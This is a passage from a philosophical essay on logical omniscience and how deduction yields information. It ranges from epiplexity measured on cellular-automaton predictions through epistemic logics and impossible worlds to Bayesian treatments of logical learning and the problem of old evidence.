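where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over the possible data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, Sᴛ(X), and measures the structure she can learn. The second part, E[log₂(1/P*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy, Hᴛ(X), and measures what looks like noise to her.

For a string of n coin tosses, the best program is a very short one that treats all strings alike, so the epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is about n. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. If the time limit is polynomial, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the same epiplexity and time-bounded entropy as the coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that a generator with a k-bit seed raises time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits, although a deterministic function can't raise Shannon entropy.

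That increase is all noise. To look for computations that also create structure, they used cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step all the cells update at once, each by a rule that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first. The dataset for each rule contained 100 million tokens, the units of data that the networks read. The first row and the rule fully determine the last row, so the last row's Shannon entropy given the first is zero.

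| Rule | A cell becomes 1 if | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | its left neighbour is 0 | fast, then complete | low | low |
| 30 | either its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of itself and its right neighbour is 1, but not both | none | low | high |
| 54 | either it is 1, or at least one neighbour is 1, but not both | slow and continuing | high | medium |

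Rule 15 has a shortcut. Each step moves the row one place to the right and swaps 0s and 1s, so after 48 steps the swaps cancel out and the result is the original row shifted 48 places. Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut. Rule 54 has partial ones, because it produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways.

Finzi and colleagues call the results of rule 30 "inherently intractable to predict with limited computation". That is too strong for this experiment, which involves only 64 × 48 = 3,072 cells, few enough for a person to fill in by hand in a day. The result shows that these networks didn't learn the calculation with this much training. In another of their experiments, networks predicted rule 30 about as well as possible when it ran forwards for 8 steps, but did worse when they had to work back from the result. This difference looks much more like the one between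 multiplying and factoring.

They also hid some cells of the starting row from the networks and ran rule 30 for 4 steps on rows of 32 cells. The computing needed to reach the best possible prediction grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the networks tried every way of filling them in. Epiplexity rose as long as only a few cells were hidden, because the networks had to learn to reason backwards as well as forwards.

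Another test with rule 54 compared networks that had to give the last row directly with networks that could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the networks that wrote out the rows did worse. Past a threshold they suddenly did better, and their measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The structure that the other networks had found was a substitute for this calculation. Theorems may also be substitutes for calculation. Someone who could effortlessly check every walk through Königsberg would not need Euler's argument about odd and even numbers of bridges.

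### From data to single proofs

Finzi and colleagues say their theory should make sense of, among other things, mathematicians deriving new knowledge from axioms. But they define their measures for random data and estimate them by training networks on whole datasets. The measures are nearly useless for a single short answer. A program that prints "83 × 97" is very short and runs at once, so the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy must be small, however long somebody took to find the factors. This is the objection about particular questions again, and it has the same remedy. We can ask about a large collection of numbers and their factors, and then a limited observer may face a great deal of time-bounded entropy where an unlimited one faces none.

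Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, does apply to individual objects. It is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce a given string. A table of the first million primes is fairly deep, because a short program takes some time to produce it. But the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, which a trivial program can print, so it is never deep, even if the question took centuries to settle. We would have to measure the depth of the proof instead, but even a short proof can be very hard to find.

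Epiplexity also doesn't measure validity. If we added 1 to every answer in a table of sums, a network would find about as much structure in the wrong answers as in the right ones.

For a particular proof, then, the best measure of the work is still the number of steps the reasoner needs to carry it out, or to find it, with the methods she actually has. This number explains only why she doesn't have the conclusion yet. Whether the conclusion is worth the work depends on what she could do with it. If she multiplies two arbitrary 50-digit numbers by hand, she does about 2,500 small multiplications and usually learns nothing she would want to know. The chessboard colouring argument takes a minute to follow and settles the question for boards of every size.

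## Logical omniscience in models of knowledge

A schoolboy who runs out of time while factoring 8051 does not know its factors, but the standard logic of knowledge implies that he does. Hintikka introduced this logic in 1962, about a decade before he wrote of a scandal of deduction. It treats knowledge, like semantic information, as the exclusion of possible worlds. An agent knows P if and only if P is true in every possible world compatible with what she knows.

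Suppose she knows P, and P entails Q. P is true in every world compatible with what she knows, and Q is true in every possible world where P is true. So Q is true in every world compatible with what she knows, which by the definition means she knows Q. If Q is a logical truth, it is true in every possible world, so she knows it whatever else she knows.

*A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Skipper, 2019) gives the same derivation for belief. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, may well follow from Peano's axioms for arithmetic. If it does, the derivation implies that anyone who believes the axioms also believes the conjecture, even if she has never seen a proof.

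### Weaker and stronger forms of closure

Knowledge is "closed" under a kind of inference if an agent who knows the premises always knows the conclusion too. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure principles, including these:

| Closure under | What the agent knows |
|---|---|
| logical truth | every logical truth, however long |
| logical equivalence | if she knows P, everything equivalent to P |
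| conjunction | if she knows "P and Q", both P and Q |
| disjunction | if she knows P, "P or Q" for every Q |
| known implication | if she knows P and "if P then Q", Q |
| entailment | everything that follows from the things she knows, taken together |

The last principle implies all the others, but two of the weaker ones together imply it. If P entails Q, then "if P then Q" is a logical truth. An agent whose knowledge is closed under logical truth knows this conditional, and if she also knows P, then by closure under known implication she knows Q. Any model that avoids the last principle must therefore give up at least one of these two.

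Necessitation is the rule that an agent knows every logical truth. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) treats it as an ad hoc assumption because it does not follow from the other axioms. Adopting the rule means assuming that the agent has complete knowledge of the possible states before she has done any thinking.

The philosopher Mattias Skipper Rasmussen (2015) thinks we can't expect an agent with limited resources to satisfy any closure principle except the trivial one that whoever knows P knows P. But he adds that such agents can still reason. If someone knows that it is snowing, and that it is cold whenever it snows, she can tell us whether it is cold. So a good model must let agents miss some consequences of what they know but still draw others.

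### Hintikka's first defence

Hintikka noticed the problem in 1962 and at first accepted it. As Jago explains, Hintikka held that his logic describes which claims people can defend. Someone who knows the premises of a valid argument may say he doesn't know whether the conclusion is true. But if we took him through the argument, it would be irrational for him to keep saying this.

Jago replies that people would not accept every valid argument. An argument may contain a sentence too long for anyone to take in, and some logicians reject classical rules. People also immediately accept some claims that don't follow by logic alone, such as that nothing is both red all over and green all over. Hintikka could avoid these counterexamples by calling a claim indefensible whenever there is a proof against it, whether or not the person would accept the proof. But then the defence amounts to saying that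 the conclusion follows when we can prove it from the premises. Nobody doubted this, and it gives no reason to think that the person knows the conclusion.

The 1962 logic is still a good description of what someone's knowledge implicitly contains. This is essentially the information that Carnap and Bar-Hillel measured, and deduction does not change it.

### Worlds that only look possible

Hintikka had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka, 1975), where he attributed logical omniscience to the assumption that every world compatible with what someone knows is logically possible. A person who has not followed up all the consequences of her knowledge may have to allow for worlds that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. If P is true and Q is not true in one of these worlds, she can know P without knowing Q. This account keeps the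 definition of knowledge and changes only the range of worlds.

Hintikka described these worlds using models that the logician Veikko Rantala had developed. A world is like an urn of individuals, from which we draw one for each quantifier in a sentence. In an ordinary world, the same individuals are available at every draw, but in an impossible one, some may disappear between draws.

For example, suppose an urn contains a red ball and a green ball, but only the red one can be drawn third. "Something is not red" is true, because we can draw the green ball first. "For some x and some y, every z is red" is also true, because z is the third draw. In an ordinary world, x and y would make no difference, so the two sentences would contradict each other. But someone who never considers more than two draws can't tell this urn from an ordinary one.

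Urn models therefore block closure under entailment only where an inference needs more draws than the agent considers. Since "and", "or" and "not" behave normally in every urn, the agent still knows every propositional tautology, even those with 100 sentence letters. Hintikka's surface information has the same limitation.

Other philosophers allow many more impossible worlds. On the most liberal view, for every set of sentences there is a world in which exactly those sentences are true. This blocks every principle in the table, but an agent can then know that it is snowing, and that it is cold whenever it snows, and still have no idea whether it is cold. On a stricter view, impossible worlds obey a logic weaker than classical logic. Bjerring and Skipper object that the agent is then omniscient about the weaker logic. The stricter view is also wrong about a computer program that generates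 classical proofs, because the program uses the ordinary rules but runs out of time.

### Why easy steps add up

Bjerring and Skipper prove that if a world contains all the easy consequences of what is true in it, it contains the hard ones too. This rules out a natural compromise, in which impossible worlds contain all the easy consequences but not the hard ones. A consequence is easy here if we can reach it by applying certain rules at most n times, where n is at least 1. Any conclusion Q with a long proof by these rules will be true in a world that contains the premises and all the easy consequences of what is true in it. The world contains the first line of the proof, because that line is one step from the premises. It then contains the second line, which is one step from what it already contains, and so on up to Q.

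The same argument applies directly to agents. Each step of a long multiplication is easy, so someone who knew every easy consequence of what she knows would know the product of two 100-digit numbers before she picked up a pencil. (D'Agostino's reasoner is in the same position at depth 0.)

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that moving from knowledge to degrees of confidence doesn't help. Anyone who understands "and" should be at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy. Suppose an agent respects every obvious entailment in this way, and that a chain of obvious steps leads from A₁ to Aₙ. If q(A) is her confidence in A, then

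q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

So she also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, even if it is not at all obvious.

It follows that anyone who is not omniscient must sometimes miss an easy consequence. Jago accepted this in later work, which Bjerring and Skipper discuss, but found it bizarre, because missing something easy looks like incompetence. He compared it to a series of colour samples that gradually change from red to another colour. We know that the red samples end somewhere but can't say where, and he thought we can likewise never say which easy consequence an agent has missed.

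Bjerring and Skipper answer with an artificial agent that believes only p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can take only one step of reasoning. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is p₂, so we can say exactly which one it has missed. They add that Jago's view doesn't explain why this agent will say "yes" when asked whether p₂ is true.

### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is that a competent reasoner need not already believe the easy consequences of her beliefs, as long as she can reach them. When we ask her whether it is cold, the question prompts her to draw the conclusion, and from then on she believes it. Their logic has one symbol for what she believes now and another for what she could come to believe:

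- Bp means that she believes p.
- ⟨n⟩Bp means that she believes p after some chain of at most n steps of reasoning.

One model of belief uses the liberal view of impossible worlds. A step of reasoning turns a world that contains p and "if p then q" into one that also contains q. The formula ⟨n⟩Bq is true if, in at most n such steps, an agent can add q to every world she regards as possible.

They prove that steps of reasoning add up. If an agent can reach p in 1 step and "if p then q" in 2 steps, she can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. This is how the theory avoids the collapse. In the chain of conditionals above, p₂ is one step away and p₁₀₁ is a hundred steps away, so being able to take any single step doesn't put an agent at the end of the chain. Her current beliefs don't have to satisfy any of the closure principles, but if she believes the premises of a proof, she can reach the conclusion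 by taking the steps in between.

The theory also represents deduction as a change in the reasoner. Before she infers q, some of the worlds she considers possible leave q open, and afterwards none do. Impossible worlds alone can describe her before or after the inference, but they don't connect the two descriptions.

But counting steps makes reasoning look easier than it is. ⟨n⟩Bp requires only that some chain of n steps leads to p, not that she would find it. If she has a choice of five steps at every stage, there are 5¹⁰ chains of ten steps, or nearly ten million. She may be able to carry out any of them easily and still not find the right one. Many people who could follow the chessboard colouring would never think of it.

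The impossible worlds also explain less than they seem to. If there is one for every set of sentences, we could get much the same results from a list of the sentences a reasoner accepts and some rules for extending it. Jago similarly thought that an older theory of Max Cresswell's could be amended to avoid its unwelcome consequences, but that the amendment turned it into a theory on which knowledge is a relation to sentences.

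### Awareness and subject matter

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept the ordinary possible worlds and added a list of the sentences an agent is aware of. In their logic, an agent implicitly knows whatever is true in every world compatible with what she knows, but she explicitly knows only the parts of it that she is aware of. The list can be any set of sentences, so any of the closure principles can fail for explicit knowledge. For example, she may explicitly know P but not "P or Q", because she has never thought of Q.

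Fagin and Halpern's definition counts too much as explicit knowledge. A mathematician who is trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture is aware of it. If it follows from axioms she knows, she knows it implicitly, so by their definition she also knows it explicitly. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a logic without this consequence, in which explicit knowledge of a conclusion also requires awareness of the inference that leads to it. Alternatively, we could stipulate that she is aware only of sentences she has already derived, but then her awareness would only record the results of her reasoning.

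Some recent theories replace the list with topics. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) divide the content of a sentence into its truth conditions and its subject matter. An example of Stalnaker's shows why we might want both. William III of England presumably knew that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or can't avoid a nuclear war with France". But William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he knew that too.

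Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, use this example to argue that someone can be ignorant of one sentence but not of a logically equivalent one. They restate omniscience as the principle that if an agent is not ignorant of something, she is not ignorant of its consequences. They then test the principle for three kinds of ignorance: knowing neither P nor its denial ("ignorance whether"), not knowing P when it is true ("unknown truth"), and believing P is false when it is true ("disbelieving"). The results below use ordinary possible worlds and no topics.

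| Freedom from ignorance is closed under | Ignorance whether | Unknown truth | Disbelieving |
|---|---|---|---|
| implication | no | no | no |
| logical truth | yes | yes | no |
| logical equivalence | yes | yes | yes |

The result in the first row has nothing to do with limited reasoning, although it looks encouraging. A contradiction implies everything, including that it is raining. An agent who knows that a contradiction is false is not ignorant whether it is true, but she may still be ignorant whether it is raining. Kubyshkina and Petrolo acknowledge that these failures come from the definitions of the three kinds of ignorance.

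They then add topics, so that an agent is also ignorant whether P if she doesn't grasp what P is about. All three closure principles now fail for all three kinds of ignorance. But in their system the topic of a complex sentence is the combined topics of its simplest parts, so someone who grasps what each of 100 letters is about is never ignorant whether a tautology in those letters is true. Topics explain why William could not even begin to reason about nuclear war. They are much less help with mathematics, where people often understand numbers or triangles perfectly well but fail to see what follows about them.

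### Knowing the fact but not the sentence

Stalnaker had a more radical proposal. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, there is only one necessary proposition, and everybody knows it. But people may not know whether a particular sentence expresses it.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, illustrates the idea with temperature. Someone walking around in a T-shirt is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. He knows how warm it is but doesn't know the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, a person who says she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces may simply not know what "dodecahedron" means.

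On this reading, knowledge is still closed under entailment, so someone who knows that P knows everything P entails, but she may not know that a sentence expressing one of those consequences is true. But a child who knows what the digits mean and how "plus" works knows facts that entail which sums are correct. If this knowledge is also closed under entailment, she knows which sums are correct, and the problem of logical omniscience returns for knowledge of which sentences are true.

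Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. If a two-digit number has the digits a and b, then it equals

10a + b = 9a + (a + b).

Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. Schwarz says that she already knew everything he told her, including everything about the words and symbols, and that he had only helped her make it explicit.

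### Beliefs in fragments

In a 1982 passage that appears in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, the philosopher David Lewis said he had once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said his beliefs were broken into fragments that guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three.

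Stalnaker used the same idea to supplement his account of sentences. On his view, each fragment is a separate set of possible worlds. A person may know P in one fragment and "if P then Q" in another, and not know Q in either. Her knowledge as a whole is therefore not closed under known implication, although she remains logically omniscient within each fragment.

Elga and Rayo develop this with an example in which two people try to think of an English word that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would agree at once that it ends in MT, but only one thinks of it. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to specify what information people can access for which purposes. They represent an agent by a table that pairs each kind of situation with a consistent set of credences. A competent agent has access to obvious logical connections between the sentences she is attending to. Different connections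 are available in different situations, so her credences can respect each connection in some situation without respecting all their combined consequences in any.

They also use the table to describe thinking. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

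At first Watson thinks the sentence might be true. Then he looks at its parts. The part before the main "&" is true exactly when S is, the last part is true exactly when W is, and the part between them denies that S and W are both true. So the sentence is a contradiction, and Watson declines the bet.

On Elga and Rayo's theory, Watson has ruled out possible worlds in which the logical symbols don't work as they actually do, excluding more of them each time he examined a part of the sentence. He has learned nothing about the weather. This directly answers the question of what information a deduction provides, but the information seems to be about language. When Russell showed that Frege's axioms led to a contradiction, Frege discovered that he had been wrong about sets, not only about symbols. Elga and Rayo reply that what a person believes depends on the whole table, so a false belief about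 sets need not correspond to any possible world in which it is true.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent still reasons too well within each fragment. Suppose she can see in a single situation that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃. Her credences in that situation are coherent, so she should also be able to see that s₁ entails s₃, which may be much harder. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* attributes this objection to Bjerring and Tang, and finds the same problem in Lewis's example. One of his fragments contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east to west and that the railway was parallel to it. Because the fragment was closed under entailment, it also contained the belief that the railway did not run north to south. But there may never have been a situation in which Lewis would have acted on that belief.

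### What a procedure can answer

Models of algorithmic knowledge represent an agent's knowledge as a procedure instead of a set of truths. The agent knows P if the procedure returns "yes" when given her information and the question whether P is true. This is close to Aaronson's suggestion that knowledge often consists in having a fast method for answering a range of questions. The procedure may not answer every question, so any of the closure principles can fail.

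*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine of this kind. It takes two formulas and applies a rule of inference to the first. If this produces the second within a fixed time, the machine reports an entailment. Otherwise it stops. It may report that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but run out of time before it gets from s₁ to s₃. This pattern was a problem for fragmentation, but we can explain it without dividing the machine's information into fragments.

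The machine's inputs determine that s₁ entails s₃, but the machine has no access to this information because nothing it does depends on the entailment. If we give it more time, its output will depend on the entailment, and it will then have access. So the theory explains how running the procedure achieves something, by giving the machine access to information that its inputs already determined.

The definition doesn't guarantee competence, since a procedure that never answers anything also satisfies it. To explain what people can and can't infer, we would need to know which procedures they use and how long these take.

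### An overlooked checkmate

Schwarz's main example is a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain his mistake by pointing out that his opponent can move her bishop to a certain square, which leaves him two options, and that she can checkmate him after either one. None of this would be new information to him, since he knew how the bishop moves and where all the pieces were. Schwarz concludes that the problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

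Schwarz therefore finds impossible worlds unhelpful. If the player thought that his move might be safe, what sort of world did he have in mind? Was it one in which the bishop couldn't move, or one in which he didn't have to respond to it? No answer seems right. This is a good objection to treating impossible worlds as situations the player imagines. It is weaker against Bjerring and Skipper, who could say that the player's worlds contain all the facts about the bishop but leave open whether the move is safe. But their worlds are then sets of sentences, and Schwarz thinks we shouldn't assume that people store information as sentences.

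Schwarz considers fragments more promising but still too crude. The player can easily combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on them, but he fails when there are seven or eight. The fragmentation models Schwarz knows of don't account for this difference.

The other repairs do not account for what changes when the player hears the explanation. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, he would have known that the move allowed checkmate as soon as someone asked him whether it did, because the question would have made him aware of the possibility. On a theory of topics, he had nothing to learn, because he already grasped all the topics involved. These theories can describe people who lack certain conclusions, but not how a deduction supplies them. Models with ordinary impossible worlds have a similar problem, because they do not explain why reminding him of things he already knew should rule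 out any worlds.

The remaining theories do better. On Bjerring and Skipper's account, the explanation supplies the steps he didn't take. On Elga and Rayo's, it directs his attention to one fact after another until he can use them together. In a model of algorithmic knowledge, someone else has done the calculation his procedure didn't complete. In each case he ends up with information in a form he can act on, much as Peirce's reasoner does when she moves Q to the open sheet.

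Schwarz thinks that memory holds information in many formats, and that people have to retrieve it in the format a task requires. Retrieval can fail because converting the information is too hard or because the memory is badly indexed. He would like a theory that doesn't assume instant access and doesn't depend on how a particular mind works. He is unsure whether one exists, because there may be no simple way to describe the pattern of what people overlook without those details.

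## Learning a consequence: the problem for probability

A chess player who has not worked out whether his move allows checkmate may still think it is probably safe. He knows the position on the board and the rules of chess, and together these settle whether it is. Bayesianism, the standard theory of credences, requires him to be certain of whatever follows from things he is certain of. It therefore rules out his doubt, even though credences come in degrees and so seem well suited to describing him.

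Bayesianism has two parts. A person's credences at any one time should obey the probability axioms. When she learns E, she should replace her credence in H with her earlier credence in H given E, which is

c(H | E) = c(H and E) / c(E).

### What the axioms require

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states the axioms as follows, where c(A) is a person's credence in A:

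- c(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- c(A) = 0 if A is a contradiction.
- c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B).

The first axiom requires certainty about every logical truth, however long it is. The axioms also limit her credences in everything else. "A or not A" is a logical truth and "A and not A" is a contradiction, so c(not A) = 1 − c(A). Now suppose A entails B. Then "B or not A" is a logical truth, and

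1 = c(B) + c(not A) − c(B and not A).

Putting 1 − c(A) in place of c(not A) gives

c(B) = c(A) + c(B and not A).

The last term can't be negative, so she must be at least as confident of B as she is of A.

It follows that a proof can never change her credences. Suppose she reads a proof of a theorem L. She already had c(L) = 1. For any claim H, "H or L" is a logical truth too, so the third axiom gives c(H and L) = c(H) + 1 − 1 = c(H). Her credence in H given L is therefore still c(H).

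In many applications this does no harm. Someone who tosses a coin 20 times to find out whether it is biased can easily see how the possible results bear on her hypotheses. Pettigrew points out that Bayesians first used their theory on problems like this one.

How much the axioms require of a person depends on which sentences she assigns credences to. The forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* imagines a language that describes only points in space and time and what occupies them. Its speaker has to be certain that a region either contains an elephant or doesn't, but she need not be certain of Fermat's last theorem. As one commenter replied, that is because she can't express the theorem and so has no credence in it. To describe a mathematician who is 90% confident of a conjecture, we need a language that can express the conjecture, and the same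 problem then arises.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The best-known defence of the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The argument assumes that credences commit people to bets. If someone is 70% confident that it will rain, she should pay any amount below $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, and sell the same bet for any amount above $7.

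Suppose a friend seals a whole number in an envelope, and consider two claims about it:

- A: the number is a prime above 3.
- C: the square of the number is one more than a multiple of 24.

A entails C, if we count arithmetic as part of logic, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did. The square of a number p is one more than (p − 1)(p + 1). If p is a prime above 3, then p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product is divisible by 8. One of them is also divisible by 3, since p is not.

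Someone who has never seen this proof might have a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in C. She will then pay $5.90 for a bet that pays her $10 if A is true, and accept $5.10 for a bet that requires her to pay $10 if C is true.

| Number in the envelope | A | C | Bet she bought on A | Bet she sold on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| such as 7 | true | true | +$4.10 | −$4.90 | −$0.80 |
| such as 25 | false | true | −$5.90 | −$4.90 | −$10.80 |
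| such as 8 | false | false | −$5.90 | +$5.10 | −$0.80 |

She loses money in every case, although both bets were worth taking by her credences. De Finetti proved that a person is open to a Dutch book if and only if her credences break the axioms.

James Joyce gave a similar argument in 1998 that does not involve money. We can measure the inaccuracy of her credences by adding the squares of their distances from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the number is 7, her inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. With a credence of 0.55 in each claim, it would have been 0.405. It would also have been lower for 25 (0.505 instead of 0.61) and for 8 (0.605 instead of 0.61), so those credences would have been more accurate whatever the number was.

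These arguments seem to show that logical ignorance is irrational. But nobody would call it irrational to have a credence of 0.5 in C before thinking about it, and scientists often seem to learn a lot by working out what a theory entails.

### Mercury and general relativity

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier discovered that the pull of the other planets, calculated by Newton's theory, does not account for all of this movement. The unexplained part is about 43 seconds of arc per century, or just over a hundredth of a degree. Einstein derived this figure from general relativity in November 1915.

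Howson (2017) notes in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Einstein had heart palpitations when he found the result and called it an "important confirmation" of the theory. Howson adds that practically all physicists have regarded it as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests, ahead of the bending of light by the Sun and the gravitational red shift.

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesianism has trouble explaining this. Let T be general relativity and E the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had been certain of E for decades, and we have just seen that learning something with a credence of 1 changes nothing. Allowing for errors of observation hardly helps. If someone's credence is 0.3 in T and 0.999 in E, her credence in T given E is 0.3/0.999, or about 0.3003. The derivation can't have made the difference either, because "T entails E" is a truth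 of logic and mathematics, and a coherent reasoner is certain of such truths from the start. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

### Garber's solution

Glymour had suggested that Einstein's discovery that T entails E, rather than E itself, supported the theory. In 1983 Daniel Garber turned this suggestion into a model. A commenter on the forum post had the same idea when he asked, "Why can't the deduction be the evidence?"

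Garber added "T entails E" to the sentences a person has credences in, and treated it as a simple sentence, like "it is raining". The axioms require certainty only about sentences that are true because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine their parts. A simple sentence has no such parts, so the person can have any credence in it. Garber kept its connection with T and E by requiring the person to rule out cases where T and "T entails E" are true but E is false.

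Suppose she is certain of E and her other credences are as follows:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| T is false | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When she finds the derivation, she rules out everything in the second column. Her new credence in T is

c(T | T entails E) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

She has raised her confidence in the theory from 0.3 to 0.5 using only the ordinary updating rule. The extra sentence is essential because, if we described her discovery as ruling out the worlds where T is true and E is false, it would have no effect. She is certain of E, so she already gives those worlds a credence of 0.

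### Why should the entailment favour the theory?

We chose the numbers in the table to produce this result. If she had given 0.12 to T and "T entails E" together, while keeping 0.3 and 0.4 for each separately, her credence in T would have stayed at 0.3. If she had given them 0.06 together, her credence in T would have fallen to 0.15. All these credences are coherent, so the model allows a derivation to support a theory but doesn't explain why it should.

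Garber tried to guarantee the rise by adding constraints. According to Howson, he only partly succeeded, and John Earman obtained the required result in 1992. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, which appeared in the same volume as Garber's treatment, had already added to it.

One way to get a guarantee is to divide up the second column. Before she does the calculation, for all she knows, T might entail E, entail that E is false, or entail neither. Suppose she gives these possibilities credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Since she knows that E is true, T must be false in the second case. If she learned only that T makes some definite prediction about Mercury, her credence in T would be 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. If she then learned that the prediction was correct, it would rise to 0.5. This rise is inevitable, because she has ruled out a possibility in which T was certainly false. So as long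 as learning that T makes a definite prediction would not lower her credence in T, learning that T entails E must raise it.

This seems a good description of Einstein's situation, since his calculation might have counted against his theory. It also explains why the astronomers' observations matter, since without them she could not have treated a different prediction as fatal to T.

Howson's main objection is that Garber attributes the support for general relativity to a logical fact, whereas physicists say that Mercury's motion confirmed the theory. Logicians can encode "T entails E" as the claim that a number with a certain property exists, so on Garber's view a truth of arithmetic can confirm a theory about gravity, which Howson finds bizarre. He accepts that the derivation made physicists more confident, but a drug could also have done that without confirming the theory.

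His alternative is an older, objective kind of Bayesianism, in which probabilities measure how plausible one claim makes another. We can then ask how plausible the anomaly is given background information that does not include it. If T entails the anomaly, the anomaly's probability given T is 1. Suppose its probability given the rival theory is 0.01. Then the anomaly multiplies the odds on T by 100, which would raise T's probability from 0.1 to about 0.92.

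This is a good explanation of why the anomaly is evidence for general relativity, in 1915 or today, but it does not explain what changed in November 1915. Howson describes a reasoner who becomes more confident when told that the theory entails the anomaly, but a reasoner who obeyed the axioms would never need to be told. The comparison with a drug is also unfair, because a derivation, unlike a drug, gives people a reason to be more confident.

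Garber's model is more seriously limited as an account of logical ignorance because his reasoner, who can be unsure of the entailments he lists as simple sentences, is still certain of every truth-functional tautology. If we state the chessboard puzzle in propositional logic, for example, she must be certain that no covering exists, even if she has never thought of the colours. Ellery Eells noticed in 1990 that she can be certain of "if U then V", because it is a tautology, while doubting "H entails E", even when H and E have the same forms as U and V. Howson calls this "selective blindness".

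### Explanations in place of entailments

Scientists can rarely deduce their observations from a theory alone, so Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replace "T entails E" with "T is a satisfactory explanation of E". They add a second sentence, "T's nearest competitor is a satisfactory explanation of E". They impose four conditions, which make T at least as credible when it explains E as when it does not, whether or not the competitor also explains E. Under these conditions, learning that T explains E raises the credence of T. They do not have to assume that anyone was certain of E.

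These conditions are plausible, but they come close to assuming the result. Howson objects that the reasoner still violates the axioms. If her background information includes the standards for a good explanation, it already entails that T explains E, so she should have been certain of this all along. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises both this proposal and a similar one by Jan Sprenger as "either unsound or under-motivated".

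Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, suggest that a theory gains support when people become more confident that only it can account for what they already know. The failures of rival explanations can therefore support it. For example, astronomers searched in vain for an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, which made it harder to explain the anomaly in that orbit in Newton's terms. But whether a rival can account for the evidence depends partly on what the rival entails, so the proposal also needs a reasoner who can be unsure of what follows from what.

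### Worlds a person has not ruled out

In 1967, long before Garber, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more general remedy. A Dutch book loses money in every possible world, and a less accurate set of credences does worse in every one. Hacking asked which worlds should count as possible.

Pettigrew develops Hacking's answer by trying out different sets of worlds. If only the actual world counted, anyone who lost a bet would have been irrational to make it. Counting every world that is possible given the nature of things is still too demanding. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Someone who doesn't know this may bet that Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and that Ture was not. She can't win the bet in any of these worlds, but she has made no mistake in reasoning.

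Pettigrew thinks that being rational means doing the best we can with our limited resources, judged from our own limited point of view. On this view, a choice is irrational only if some alternative is better in every world that the person has not yet ruled out. Hacking called these worlds personally possible. People can rule out a world by observation, by listening to others or by logical reasoning. Since they have not done all the reasoning they could, some of their personally possible worlds will be logically impossible. (Pettigrew takes no position on what such impossible worlds are, and requires only that each sentence is true or false in each of them.)

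Before the person with the envelope sees the proof, she has not ruled out a world where the number is a prime above 3 but its square is not one more than a multiple of 24. In that world she wins both bets and makes $9.20. So from her point of view the two bets are not certain to lose.

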